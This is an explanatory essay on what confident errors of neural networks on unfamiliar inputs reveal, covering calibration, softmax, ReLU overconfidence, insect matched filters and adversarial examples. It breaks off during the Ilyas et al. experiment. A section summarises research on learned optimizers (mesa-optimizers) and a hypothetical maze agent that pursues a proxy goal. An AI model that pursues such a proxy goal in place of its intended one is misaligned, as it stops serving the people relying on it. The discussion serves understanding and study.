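# What confident errors on unfamiliar inputs show about how neural networks work

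## What does it mean to read a confident error as a sign of a narrow filter?

A neural network is a program that computes its outputs using a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights slightly, example by example, until the outputs are close to the answers people want on the training data. Networks trained this way can recognise objects in photographs, play board games and steer robots, but they often give wrong answers with high confidence on inputs unlike their training data.

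Researchers have taken such errors as evidence about what goes on inside the network. The evidence includes adversarial examples (inputs deliberately altered, often imperceptibly, so that a network gets them wrong), texture bias (a tendency to go by an object's surface rather than its shape), and overconfidence on blurred or otherwise changed images. These all seem to suggest that a network is a collection of narrow detectors, each of which a few cues can trigger. One might then conclude that a system made of such parts only reacts, and never compares alternatives or plans.

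### A cat, a dog and an airplane

A phone app that sorts pet photographs into cats and dogs uses a classifier, a network that assigns an input to one of a fixed list of classes. For each photograph, the network computes one raw score per class, called a logit. A formula called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Logits of 1 for cat and 4 for dog become roughly 5% and 95%. The app answers "dog", and the 95% is its confidence. If the app is well calibrated, about 95% of the answers it gives with this confidence are right.

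With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the gap between the logits. Logits of −6 and −3 also give 95% for dog, although both scores are now low. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) gives a three-class example where two quite different sets of logits both produce a top probability of 0.70, because softmax keeps the order of the scores but discards their absolute size.

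Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a cat-dog classifier may confidently label a picture of an airplane as a cat or a dog if the picture happens to contain features that separate the two. The airplane is an out-of-distribution input, meaning one from a different source or condition than the training data. A photograph of a real cat taken at night through a dirty lens is also out-of-distribution. Changes in lighting, blur or camera position between training and use are called dataset shift.

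The two cases differ in a way that matters for reading errors. If the app calls the dark cat a dog, a right answer was available and the network missed it. If it calls the airplane a dog, no right answer was on the list, and only the confidence can be at fault. Even the confidence is less absurd than it looks. As Li and colleagues stress, a classifier's probabilities concern which of its known labels fits best, and leave aside whether the input belongs with the training data at all. So 95% means "dog rather than cat". (One practical result, which *CORE* (2026) describes as a blind spot, is that warning systems working only from the logits miss any unfamiliar input that happens to produce confident ones.)

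### Matched filters and a beetle

A narrow filter is a detector that responds to a few cues that accompanied the target in training and ignores most other information. The idea has an established parallel in biology, where evolution takes the place of training. In 1987 the biologist Rüdiger Wehner applied the engineers' term "matched filter" to animal senses. Insects have small brains and limited energy, so they cannot process everything that reaches the eye. *Matched filtering and the ecology of vision in insects* (2015) quotes Wehner's definition, in which matched filters sharply limit what the brain can pick up but "free the brain from the need to perform more intricate computations".

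Wehner's own example was the compass of bees and desert ants, which steer by the pattern of polarised light in the sky. A small region at the upper rim of the eye holds receptors whose preferred directions of polarisation roughly copy the average layout of that pattern. As the insect turns on the spot, their summed response peaks when its body lines up with the sky's plane of symmetry, which runs through the sun. The insect doesn't measure the polarisation of one patch of sky and work out the sun's position by spherical geometry, though an animal could in principle do so.

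Wehner and his co-workers inferred this filter from the errors it caused. They trained bees and ants under the open sky and then showed them a single direction of polarised light. The animals set off at the wrong angle by a predictable amount, because the template in the eye stays fixed while the real pattern in the sky changes with the height of the sun. The group reconstructed the template from more than 10,000 data points, and the anatomy of the eye later turned out to match it. They also fooled bees with unpolarised light by varying its brightness as the bees turned. It is therefore possible to infer a filter from errors, but doing so here took systematic errors, a model that predicted their size, and an examination of the eye.

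*Eyes Matched to the Prize* (Kohn, Heath and Behnia, 2018) extends the term from sense organs to whole circuits. Dragonflies have neurons that respond to moving objects between 1 and 3 degrees wide, which is about the size of prey seen against the sky. Fruit flies have cells that are excited by outward motion and inhibited by inward motion, which makes the cells good detectors of an approaching predator. The tuning of such circuits can also shift, so a filter that is narrow at any given moment need not be fixed. For example, certain motion-sensitive cells in flies respond best to patterns at about 1 Hz when the fly rests and at 5–10 Hz when it flies.

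The most famous example of a filter accepting the wrong object involves Australian jewel beetles. *Beetles on the Bottle* (Gwynne and Rentz, 1983) reported that males tried to mate with discarded stubbies, which are squat brown beer bottles. The two biologists placed four stubbies on open ground, and within half an hour two of them had attracted beetles. Six males mounted bottles in all. According to KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013), which quotes the paper, the males stayed until the researchers removed them, and one held on while ants bit its genitals.

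The response was vigorous and wrong, and apparently very little triggered it. The female is large, golden brown and covered in dimples, and the bottle was also large and golden brown, with small bumps near the base. But Gwynne and Rentz only suggest that colour and the reflection from the bumps were the causes. Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize WINNER* recounts that wine bottles of a different brown attracted no beetles, which is some evidence for colour, and Rentz himself guessed colour in Live Science's *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles*. According to KUNC, the brewers later removed the bumps and the beetles lost interest. That would be evidence for the bumps, except that the newer bottles are mostly darker too. Any account of which cue attracted the beetles is therefore still a guess, though a good one.

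The pair also proposed that the bottle acts as a "supernormal releaser", an exaggerated female, browner and shinier than any real one. If they are right, the vigour of the beetle's response reflects how well the bottle fits the filter, not how much it resembles a beetle overall. The beetle resembles the app with its airplane in this respect, though the beetle's persistence is not a probability.

### Search, and what makes a system an optimizer

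Search means generating candidate actions or plans, scoring them and choosing by the scores. A route planner searches when it lists several ways to the airport, estimates how long each would take and picks the fastest. A specialised routine is a fixed learned response to a recognised type of situation, made without comparing options. The beetle's mounting of the bottle looks like such a routine.

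Where the search happens also matters. In external search, people write the search procedure, which calls a network to propose and score candidates. The learned part that scores them is the evaluator. The strongest Go and chess programs of the last decade grew out of this design. In internal search, a trained network generates and scores candidates within its own activations, without a search program around it.

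Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) based their definition of an optimizer on this idea in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. A system is an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. The definition depends on a system's internal structure, not its behaviour. Their example of a system that is not an optimizer is a bottle cap, which reliably keeps water in a bottle but runs no search; its designer did the searching. They say that image classifiers, in general, are not optimizers either, although training has optimized them for low error.

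A mesa-optimizer is a trained network that is itself an optimizer. (The paper takes "mesa" from a Greek word for "below", since this optimizer sits one level below the training procedure that produced it.)

### The inference in four steps

With these terms in place, the reading of confident errors comes apart into four steps:

1. The network gives a wrong answer, with high confidence, to an unfamiliar input.
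2. So a few cues in the input drove the answer.
3. So the network's detectors are narrow filters.
4. So the whole system is a stack of specialised routines, with no search in it.

Steps 1 to 3 are about perception, while step 4 is about search. People can easily move from one to the other without noticing because "narrow" sounds like a description of the whole system.

Reading a confident error as a sign of a narrow filter requires a confidence figure that measures how sure the network is of its answer. The 95% for the airplane doesn't quite do that, because the network had to choose between dog and cat, and the figure only shows how strongly it favored dog. Errors under dataset shift are better evidence, because the right answer was among the options and the network still gave most of the probability to another. Even then, one example only shows that a confident error is possible. A claim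 about how the network works also needs the rate of such errors and some idea of how confident the network is when it is right.

Showing that an error came from relying on a few cues takes an experiment that changes one cue and leaves the rest alone. In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by location. New pictures with the same layout cannot distinguish the three. When the researchers moved the shapes around, performance fell to random guessing, which showed that the network had learned location. Varying the size of the shapes would have tested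 the pixel-counting rule.

An airplane differs from a pet in nearly every respect, so the app's mistake doesn't show which cues it used. High confidence doesn't imply that the cues were few, either, because thirty weak cues that all favour "dog" can produce the same gap between the logits as one strong cue. Identifying cues is also a familiar difficulty in the study of animal behaviour. Geirhos and colleagues recount a story about rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences of colour, although rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint instead, and the ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell.

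Even if the experiment shows that one cue drove one answer, it does not establish the claim about detectors in general. A network that fails on cows at the beach probably relies on grass to recognise cows, but it may not rely on the road to recognise cars. The network may also have extracted other information without using it for this answer, which is different from never extracting it.

Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Dogs and cats overlapped heavily in the features of the network's second-to-last layer. A standard measure of how far an input lies from the training data scored 0.537 at picking out the dogs, where 0.5 is chance. Training had never required the network to tell cats from dogs, and it had not learned to. This supports narrowness in one sense, since the cat detector contains little beyond what it needed to separate the training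 classes. But the detector may still use many cues, because fur, four legs, ears and a tail would all separate a cat from a truck, and dogs have all of them too.

With larger networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the same authors found that the distance measure improved by more than 10 percentage points on average when they kept only the most relevant directions in feature space. The networks had therefore extracted some information about unfamiliarity, but the usual score obscured it by including irrelevant features. Choosing the right directions required access to the unfamiliar images themselves, so the method was not a practical remedy. But the result means that a network can give a confident wrong answer even when its features contain more information than the answer suggests.

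Concluding from a confident error that a network doesn't search is a different kind of inference. If a system's internal structure is what makes it an optimizer, as Hubinger and colleagues hold, then no single wrong output can show that a system isn't one. Most of the famous confident errors come from image classifiers, which choose among labels and have no plans to compare, so their lack of search would be unsurprising whether their detectors were narrow or broad.

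There is still a reasonable argument for step 4. Training favours whatever solves the training task using few of the network's resources. If this produces shortcuts in the perceptual layers, it may well produce them in the rest of the system too. Hubinger and colleagues accept much of this. They expected training to produce "a network of highly-tuned heuristics" in many cases at the time, where training used vastly more computation than running the finished model.

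They also explain when the pressure should run the other way. Suppose a system faces N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Training can spend a total optimization effort P. The finished network spends an effort x on searching whenever it meets a situation, and producing a network that can search that hard costs training f(x). The effort that goes into each situation is then

(P − f(x)) / N + x.

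As N grows, the share from training shrinks towards zero, while x does not shrink. Tic-tac-toe needs only a few rules, so search is unnecessary. Go has far too many positions for a ready-made response to each, so a general search procedure may be the more efficient solution there. The paper describes this as a toy model with questionable simplifying assumptions, and it makes no predictions about any particular network. But it does show that the claim that training finds the most efficient solution is not by itself an argument against search.

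Narrow perception and search can also occur together, as another of their examples, a hypothetical one, shows. An agent learns to reach the door in a series of mazes where every door happens to be red. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, it may travel efficiently to a red object. Its cue is as narrow as the beetle's. Yet the agent may have compared routes through the unfamiliar maze and planned a path to something red, or it may have followed turning habits that happened to work. The mistake looks the same in both cases. To tell them apart, an observer would have to examine how the agent chose its path, by looking inside the network or by changing the maze.

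## Why do networks answer unfamiliar inputs with confidence, and do current ones still do so?

The inference from a confident error to a narrow filter starts with a confidence figure, such as the pet app's 95% for an airplane. That figure depends on what the detectors picked up in the picture, but also on the formula that produces it, the training recipe and the size of the numbers in the input. Some of the last three can change the confidence a great deal without changing any detector.

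### Softmax has no share for "neither"

Suppose a classifier has K classes and computes the logits z_1 to z_K. Softmax gives class k the probability

p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_K)).

The denominator is the sum of all the numerators, so the K probabilities add up to 1 for every input, and no probability is left for an object that belongs to none of the classes. The least confident answer the pet app can give is 50% cat and 50% dog. With ten classes, the top probability can be as low as 10%, and with a thousand, 0.1%.

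This forces the network to give an answer, but not a confident one, since the formula also allows an equal split. High confidence requires a wide gap between the logits, and ordinary training widens the gaps. The usual training penalty, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the right class. With two classes, if the right class's logit is 1 higher than the other, its probability is 73% and the penalty is 0.31. If it is 5 higher, the probability is 99.3% and the penalty is 0.007. The penalty never reaches zero, so training can always reduce it a little by widening the gap on photographs that the network already gets right. Enlarging the last layer's weights does this and also widens the gaps for airplanes.

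### Confidence far from the training data

Reports of high confidence on strange inputs go back at least to the "fooling images" of Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015), which networks labelled with high confidence although people could not recognise anything in them. The most common kind of network is built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that, for almost any input x, a ReLU classifier's confidence on the scaled input αx approaches 100% as α grows without limit.

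The proof relies on each unit being either on or off. As long as no unit switches, the network only multiplies and adds, so the logit of each class k is a linear function of the input, v_k · x + a_k, with fixed weights v_k and a fixed constant a_k. The points where units switch divide the input space into finitely many convex regions with flat sides. Multiplying the input by a steadily growing α moves it outwards along a straight line. Because the regions are convex, the input can't leave one and return to it, and because there are finitely many, it must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From there on, the logit of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k. The gap between the leading class and any other grows linearly with α, and softmax turns this widening gap into a probability that approaches 1.

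The theorem's one condition is that no two classes have identical weights in that last region. Hein and colleagues call this condition very weak, and ordinary training seems unlikely to violate it.

If the logits for dog and cat are (1, 0), the network's confidence in dog is 73%. If we ignore the constants, multiplying the input by 5 changes the logits to (5, 0) and raises the confidence to 99.3%. Multiplying by 10 instead raises it to 99.995%. The larger input contains no new dog-like detail, since the ratios between its numbers are unchanged.

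Photographs can't grow like this, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. Hein and colleagues tested how much this protects a network. They scaled up pictures of random noise until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 8.1 for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and only 1.5 for one trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They then cut the scaled values back to the permitted range, and the ordinarily trained networks still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the resulting pictures. These were valid images but very unusual ones, since at a factor of 8 about seven in eight pixel values end up at the maximum.

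Less contrived inputs gave less extreme results. The table shows the average top confidence of Hein and colleagues' ordinarily trained networks on test pictures from the same collection as their training pictures, pictures from another collection, and blurred random noise.

| Training collection | Own test pictures | Another collection | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.1% | 82.1% (handwritten letters) | 46.3% |
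| SVHN (house numbers) | 98.0% | 73.2% (CIFAR-10) | 72.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (ten classes) | 94.9% | 80.0% (house numbers) | 82.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes) | 75.1% | 57.0% (house numbers) | 61.4% |

In every row, the network is less confident on the unfamiliar pictures than on the kind it was trained on. Still, none of its classes fits the unfamiliar pictures, and its confidence on them is far above what an equal split across classes would give (1% for CIFAR-100 and 10% for the others).

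Radial basis function networks, an older design, give uncertain predictions far from their training data. Each unit responds to inputs near one stored training example, and its response fades with distance. Far from all the examples, every unit's output is close to zero, so the logits are too, and softmax assigns the classes nearly equal probabilities. Hein and colleagues proved this as well. The result counts against treating far-off confidence as a sign of narrow detectors, because these units respond only to a narrow range of inputs, yet the network's confidence is low. A ReLU unit responds to everything on one side of a boundary, and more strongly the further the input is from that boundary. It may still be narrow in the sense that matters for shortcuts, by depending on few cues, but its unlimited range produces the confidence in the theorem.

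Training can remove much of the excess confidence. Hein and colleagues added noise pictures to the training data and penalised the network for not spreading its confidence equally across the classes on them. They also searched near each noise picture for the version that made the network most confident, and trained on that. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence fell from 82.5% to 10.0% on noise and from 80.0% to 26.3% on house numbers, while its error rate on CIFAR-10 test pictures barely changed, from 8.87% to 8.44%. Its average confidence was still 76.4% on CIFAR-100, whose pictures look much more like the training set. Scaling an input could also still raise the network's confidence to 99.9%, although it now took a median factor of 45.3.

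Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, removed the problem far from the training data by adjusting the classifier's answer. They fitted two rough statistical models, one of the training pictures and one of pictures in general, and used them to decide how far to mix the answer with an equal split between the classes. If the classifier gives "dog" 99.3%, and the input is 99 times as probable under the model of general pictures as under the model of training pictures, the final answer is one part 99.3% to 99 parts 50%, or about 50.5%. The app still says "dog", because the mixing never changes the order of the classes. They proved that every class approaches an equal share as the input moves away from the training data.

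### Drift towards a blind guess

With real pictures and texts, confidence often falls as inputs become stranger, although the theorem might suggest that it climbs steadily. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that as high-dimensional inputs become less familiar, a network's outputs tend to move towards a constant, which is close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, that guess is the share of each class in the training data. If 60% of the app's training photographs showed dogs, it would be 60% dog and 40% cat.

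The group used eight datasets, among them photographs, faces, skin lesions and product reviews. They measured how unfamiliar new data was by how easily a simple second model could be trained to tell it from the training data. As unfamiliarity rose, the main network's outputs moved closer to the blind guess. This held for images and text and for three different training penalties. Some of the networks predicted a value together with a margin of uncertainty, and that margin grew on stranger inputs, so the effect is not just all outputs shrinking towards zero.

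Kang and colleagues traced the drift to a loss of signal as the input passes through the layers. Each layer multiplies the features it receives by its weights and adds constants, called biases. After training, the weights respond strongly only to a limited set of directions, mostly those occupied by features of the training data. The features of an unfamiliar input lie partly outside those directions, so less of the signal gets through each layer, and the loss compounds. Near the end of the network, the biases make up most of what is left. The researchers also computed what a late layer would output with no incoming signal, and the result was close to the blind guess.

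If this account is right, tuning layers to a limited set of directions usually makes a network less confident on unfamiliar inputs, because the layers pass on little of whatever lies outside those directions. A confident error then requires an unfamiliar input that happens to match the tuning, as the airplane might.

The exceptions that Kang and colleagues report fit this fairly well. Adversarial examples made from handwritten digits produced larger features than the ordinary digits and pushed the outputs further from the blind guess. A network that estimated ages from faces drifted towards the blind guess when the researchers blurred the pictures, but gave higher ages instead when they added speckled noise. They suspect that the network had learned to use uneven texture as a stand-in for wrinkles. That would be an example of a narrow filter, but they did not test this hypothesis.

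The drift and the theorem can both be true because they concern different ways of being far from the training data. Hein and colleagues let the size of the input grow without limit. In the experiments of Kang and colleagues, the content of the picture changes while its values stay in an ordinary range, and their mathematical analysis explicitly limits the size of the input. Suppose a clear photograph gives "dog" a lead of 3 over "cat", which means 95% confidence. In a badly blurred copy, most of the signal fails to pass through the layers, and the lead falls to 0.2, or 55% confidence. If every value in the blurred copy is then multiplied by 25, again ignoring the constants, the lead rises to 5 and the confidence to 99.3%. Some signal survives the blurring, so a large enough factor can always make up for the loss.

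The theorem is also the stronger claim, because it establishes that confident answers exist in almost every direction, while the drift is only a tendency and often an incomplete one. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence was 80.0% on house numbers, down from 94.9% on familiar pictures. This drop is in the direction that Kang and colleagues describe, but the network is still badly overconfident on house numbers.

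The effect of the drift depends on which answers the network can give. In another experiment, Kang and colleagues offered a reward of 1 for naming the right class out of ten, a penalty of 4 for naming a wrong one, and nothing for abstaining. A guess made without seeing the picture is right one time in ten and earns −3.5 on average, so the best choice in that case is to abstain. A network they trained to predict these rewards abstained more often as they added noise to the pictures. A standard classifier never abstained, because "abstain" had never been a right answer in its training.

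### Calibration on shifted data

Whether a fall in confidence is large enough depends on how far accuracy has fallen with it. The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort a network's answers into bins by confidence, find the average confidence and the accuracy in each bin, and take the average size of the difference, weighted by the number of answers:

ECE = Σ_j (n_j / n) × |accuracy_j − confidence_j|,

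where n_j is the number of answers in bin j and n the total. Suppose the pet app gives 60 answers with 95% confidence and gets 51 of them right, which is 85%. It gives another 40 with 70% confidence and gets 30 right, which is 75%. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. The app is overconfident in one bin and underconfident in the other, and ECE adds the two together as if they were the same fault.

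A low ECE doesn't show that a network is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) points out that a predictor that gives the base rate for every input can be perfectly calibrated. If 60% of a set of photographs show dogs, an app that answers "dog, 60%" to every one has an ECE of zero. Networks also drift towards this blind guess on strange inputs, so a network could become better calibrated on them by extracting less information from them.

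Guo, Pleiss and colleagues reported in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that calibration had worsened even as error rates fell, with networks typically overconfident. They connected this with larger networks and newer ways of normalising and regularising them. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), by Minderer and colleagues, cites a 2019 finding by Ovadia and colleagues that accuracy and calibration both deteriorate under dataset shift. But Minderer's group found that the leading designs at the time were better calibrated than their predecessors and held up better under shift.

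Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three older image classifiers with three they call current-generation (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA). On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the newer ones were more accurate but worse calibrated, and they tended to be underconfident, whereas earlier networks had been overconfident. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094. If all of that error is underconfidence, its average confidence was about 77%. An older Vision Transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, was right 81.8% of the time, with an ECE of 0.038.

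The researchers then tested all six on 97 shifted versions of ImageNet. They made 95 of these by applying 19 kinds of corruption, such as fog, blur and compression, at five levels of severity. As the severity rose, accuracy fell in every network, while calibration error grew in the older networks and shrank in the newer ones. On ImageNet-V2, a set of 10,000 photographs that other researchers collected later by the original procedure, ECE was 0.022 to 0.037 lower than on ImageNet itself for the newer networks and 0.016 to 0.051 higher for the older ones.

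Part of this improvement comes from two errors cancelling out. Hekler and colleagues note that shift tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy in all the networks. A network that starts out underconfident can therefore undergo some of this change before it becomes overconfident. The improvement doesn't show that the newer networks recognise unfamiliar pictures as unfamiliar. Part of it is real, though, because the move towards overconfidence was much smaller in the newer networks, and ConvNeXt remained underconfident even under severe shift.

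The hardest set was ImageNet-A, which consists of 7,500 unaltered photographs. Accuracy dropped substantially in all six networks. The three older ones became badly calibrated, while the newer ones stayed about as well calibrated as before, and ConvNeXt's calibration improved slightly. The comparison is somewhat unfair to one of the older networks, a ResNet-50, because the photographs were chosen for having misled networks of that type. But the other two older networks also did badly, though they didn't have that disadvantage.

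The results were different on medical images. Hekler and colleagues adapted four of the designs to breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, skin lesions and retinal scans. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small detectors across the whole image, were better calibrated than transformers on all four kinds of image, whether the design was old or new. When the researchers corrupted the skin images, calibration error rose along with classification error in every network, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. The stability on ImageNet therefore doesn't come from the design alone. Hekler and colleagues think it comes mostly from extensive earlier training on similar images, though they did not vary the possible causes one at a time. The amount of earlier training probably doesn't explain everything, since the older Vision Transformer had also first been trained on a large ImageNet collection.

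In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with shifts that occur in practice, such as a new mammography scanner, a different way of staining tissue, or wildlife cameras in new places. Models that started from a foundation model, a large network already trained on broad data, were consistently better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch. After a further comparison, the researchers attributed the gain to the earlier training rather than to the networks' larger size.

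The training target mattered too. With label smoothing, the target for a dog photograph is slightly less than 100% dog. It is 97.5% with two classes and the amount of smoothing that Roschewitz and colleagues used. They combined label smoothing with a second penalty that favours less concentrated probabilities. Before any later correction, the combination gave the lowest calibration error under shift on seven of the eight tasks, and on two of them it halved the error. It often made calibration on familiar data worse. The newer ImageNet networks seem to show the same trade-off, and regularisation of this kind is one explanation that Hekler and colleagues leave open for those networks' underconfidence.

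Severe overconfidence still occurs, however. Lehmann and colleagues tested 16 encoders, which are networks that turn an image into features for a small classifier to use. Eight had been trained on satellite or aerial imagery, seven on ordinary photographs, and one was an untrained baseline. On four collections of clear satellite pictures, the two trained groups did about equally well, with accuracies of about 84% to 85% and expected calibration errors (ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 0.034 and 0.038. When the researchers added artificial cloud at the middle level of severity, average accuracy over all 16 fell from 84% to 34%, and the ECE of every encoder but one rose above 0.2. At the highest level, average accuracy was 15% and the ECE ranged from 0.32 to 0.82, nearly all of it due to overconfidence.

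At the highest severity, cloud covers the whole image, so the right label may be impossible to recover, and the model can be faulted only for its confidence, as with the airplane. But the pattern was already clear under lighter cloud, and sensor noise produced it too. The encoders trained specifically on satellite images were more overconfident than the others at every severity and for every type of corruption. Confidence was also a poor guide to which answers to discard. Under heavy cloud, dropping the least confident tenth barely improved accuracy.

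If a classifier of everyday photographs was trained with a recent recipe, its confidence may well be too low on familiar pictures and about right on moderately shifted ones. A satellite or medical classifier can still be overconfident on unfamiliar inputs, sometimes even with the same architecture.

### The same features at a different confidence

Temperature scaling, a standard remedy for miscalibration, divides all the logits by a single number T, the temperature, before softmax turns them into probabilities. Researchers choose T after training, using held-out examples. A temperature above 1 lowers the top probability, and a temperature below 1 raises it. For example, the logits (4, 1, 0) give probabilities of about 94%, 5% and 2% at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 2, the logits become (2, 0.5, 0) and the probabilities are about 74%, 16% and 10%. At a temperature of 0.5, the logits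 become (8, 2, 0) and the top probability is about 99.7%.

The network still computes the same features from the same cues, and this division doesn't change how it ranks the classes for any picture, so it makes the same mistakes. But the effect on confidence can be large. Hekler and colleagues found that temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE on ImageNet from 0.094 to 0.016, and the Vision Transformer's from 0.038 to 0.021.

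This is bad news for any argument that runs from the level of confidence to the kind of detector. If a 94% error were evidence of a narrow filter, the same error at 74% should be weaker evidence, but the filter in question is the same one. The argument fails in the other direction as well. Ordinary training would push a network towards near-certainty on the stars and moons with any of the three rules that fit them. So identical features can produce different confidence, and different features can produce the same confidence. (A game program's confidence in a lost position is open to the same kind of rescaling.)

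Comparing confidence within one network gives better evidence for the inference, because with two classes, changing the temperature doesn't change which photographs the app is more confident about. If the app gives a dark cat a higher probability of being a dog than it gives most real dogs, that ordering comes from the logits, not the temperature. The ordering shows that the dark cat strongly activates whatever separates dogs from cats in the network, but not whether that is one cue or many.

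Temperature scaling also has limits. The theorem about ReLU networks still holds, because a large enough input makes up for any fixed temperature. At T = 2 the logits (5, 0) give 92% confidence instead of 99.3%, but doubling the input restores the 99.3%. Temperature scaling can also worsen calibration under ordinary shift, since researchers normally choose the temperature on clean data. On the most heavily corrupted ImageNet pictures, it raised EVA's ECE by 0.034. One likely reason is that scaling raises the confidence of an underconfident network, which makes it more overconfident when corruption lowers its accuracy. In the satellite tests of Lehmann and colleagues, it made almost no difference under moderate cloud, where the average ECE of the satellite-trained encoders was 0.403 with scaling and 0.400 without.

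Roschewitz and colleagues got better results under shift by adding unrelated pictures of textures to the held-out examples, about one for every ten familiar ones. This helped single models even in medical imaging. The method that fits only a temperature again left the network's features unchanged.

Some evidence links overconfidence to how little an encoder's features change when a picture is corrupted. Lehmann and colleagues compared the representations that each encoder produced for clear and corrupted pictures, using a similarity score that equals 1 when the arrangement of the pictures relative to one another is unchanged. The satellite-trained encoders averaged about 0.82 and those trained on ordinary photographs about 0.61, yet the satellite-trained encoders' representations had lost just as much of the information needed for the task. In all 15 combinations of corruption and severity,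 encoders whose representations changed less tended to lose more calibration, although the correlation was usually moderate. A plausible explanation is that a classifier whose features barely change when a cloud covers the scene receives nothing that would lower its confidence.

That sounds like a narrow filter, because the features ignore a large change in the picture. Lehmann and colleagues stress that the evidence is only correlational, and the two groups of encoders also differ in design, size and training recipe. Panopticon, one of the satellite-trained encoders, had a similarity score of 0.79, well into the rigid range, and produced the fewest overconfident errors of them all.

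## Do adversarial examples show that classifiers rely on brittle features?

A network's confidence is a poor guide to the features it detects because confidence depends on many other things too. Adversarial examples seem more informative, because the change to the image is small and fully known, and the right answer is still one of the labels the network can choose. If a change that people can't see makes the network classify a dog as a cat, the network is responding to something people can't see. That could be a cue it relies on, or a disturbance that has little to do with how it normally recognises cats.

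### Ten thousand small changes

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed that an optimisation procedure could reliably find small changes to a picture that make an image classifier give a wrong answer. For ImageNet photographs, the altered pictures looked the same as the originals. Other networks often misclassified the same altered pictures, including networks with a different design or different training images. The group was puzzled that a network could generalise well and still fail on such pictures. They suggested that adversarial examples lie close to nearly every ordinary picture but are so improbable that test sets almost never contain one.

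*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed a simpler explanation, that many small changes to an input can add up to a large change in the output. Suppose a detector multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who can change each input by at most ε raises the total most by increasing the inputs with positive weights and decreasing those with negative weights. If the weights have an average size of m, the total rises by ε × m × n. The attacker has to keep ε small so that people don't notice the changes, but n grows with the number of pixels.

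Suppose the pet app takes 10,000 inputs, and the weights behind the gap between its dog and cat logits have an average size of 0.05. Changing every input by 0.01, in whichever direction raises the gap, raises it by 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 5. A gap of −2, which gives "dog" a probability of 12%, becomes 3, which gives it 95%. If each input instead goes up or down by 0.01 at random, the effects mostly cancel, so the gap typically moves by about 0.05 and the probability of "dog" by about half a percentage point.

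Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave almost linearly because people design them that way to make them easier to train. To attack a network, they worked out whether raising or lowering each pixel would increase the training penalty, then shifted every pixel by the same amount, ε, in that direction. A shift about the size of the smallest step in an ordinary digital image was enough to make GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, label a panda as a gibbon. On handwritten digits, they changed each pixel by up to a quarter of the range from black to white, which leaves the digits easy for people to read. One network got 89.4% of them wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

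A later measurement counts against the linear part of the explanation. If that part were right, a picture and its altered copy should lie in the same linear region of the network, where no unit switches on or off between them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie in different regions, and that the network is less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. This refutes the assumption as stated. But a network can keep roughly the same slope across many regions, so the small changes could still add up.

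The arithmetic is evidence against the idea that the detector is a narrow filter that depends on a few cues. In the example, each of the 10,000 inputs moves the gap by only 0.0005, and the attack works because the detector responds slightly to all of them. The arithmetic doesn't show whether the weights match anything real in photographs of dogs and cats or are an accident of training.

### A training set that looks mislabelled

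Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the weights match something real. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number. With two classes, they write the label y as +1 or −1. A feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) over the data is positive, meaning that the feature tends to point to the right class. A useful feature is also robust if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst permitted change δ to every picture:

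average of [ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0.

Suppose that the average of y · f(x) is 0.3 for each of two features. One measures a coarse property, such as the outline of the ears. The attacker can lower its average by at most 0.05, to 0.25, so it still points to the right class. The other measures a fine pattern in the pixels. The attacker can lower its average by as much as 0.5, to −0.2, which makes it point to the wrong class. Ordinary training favors neither feature, because both reduce the penalty equally on unaltered pictures.

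To test whether networks really use features of the second kind, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that contained almost nothing else:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on normal pictures.
2. For each training picture, they chose a target class and altered the picture slightly until the classifier assigned it to that class.
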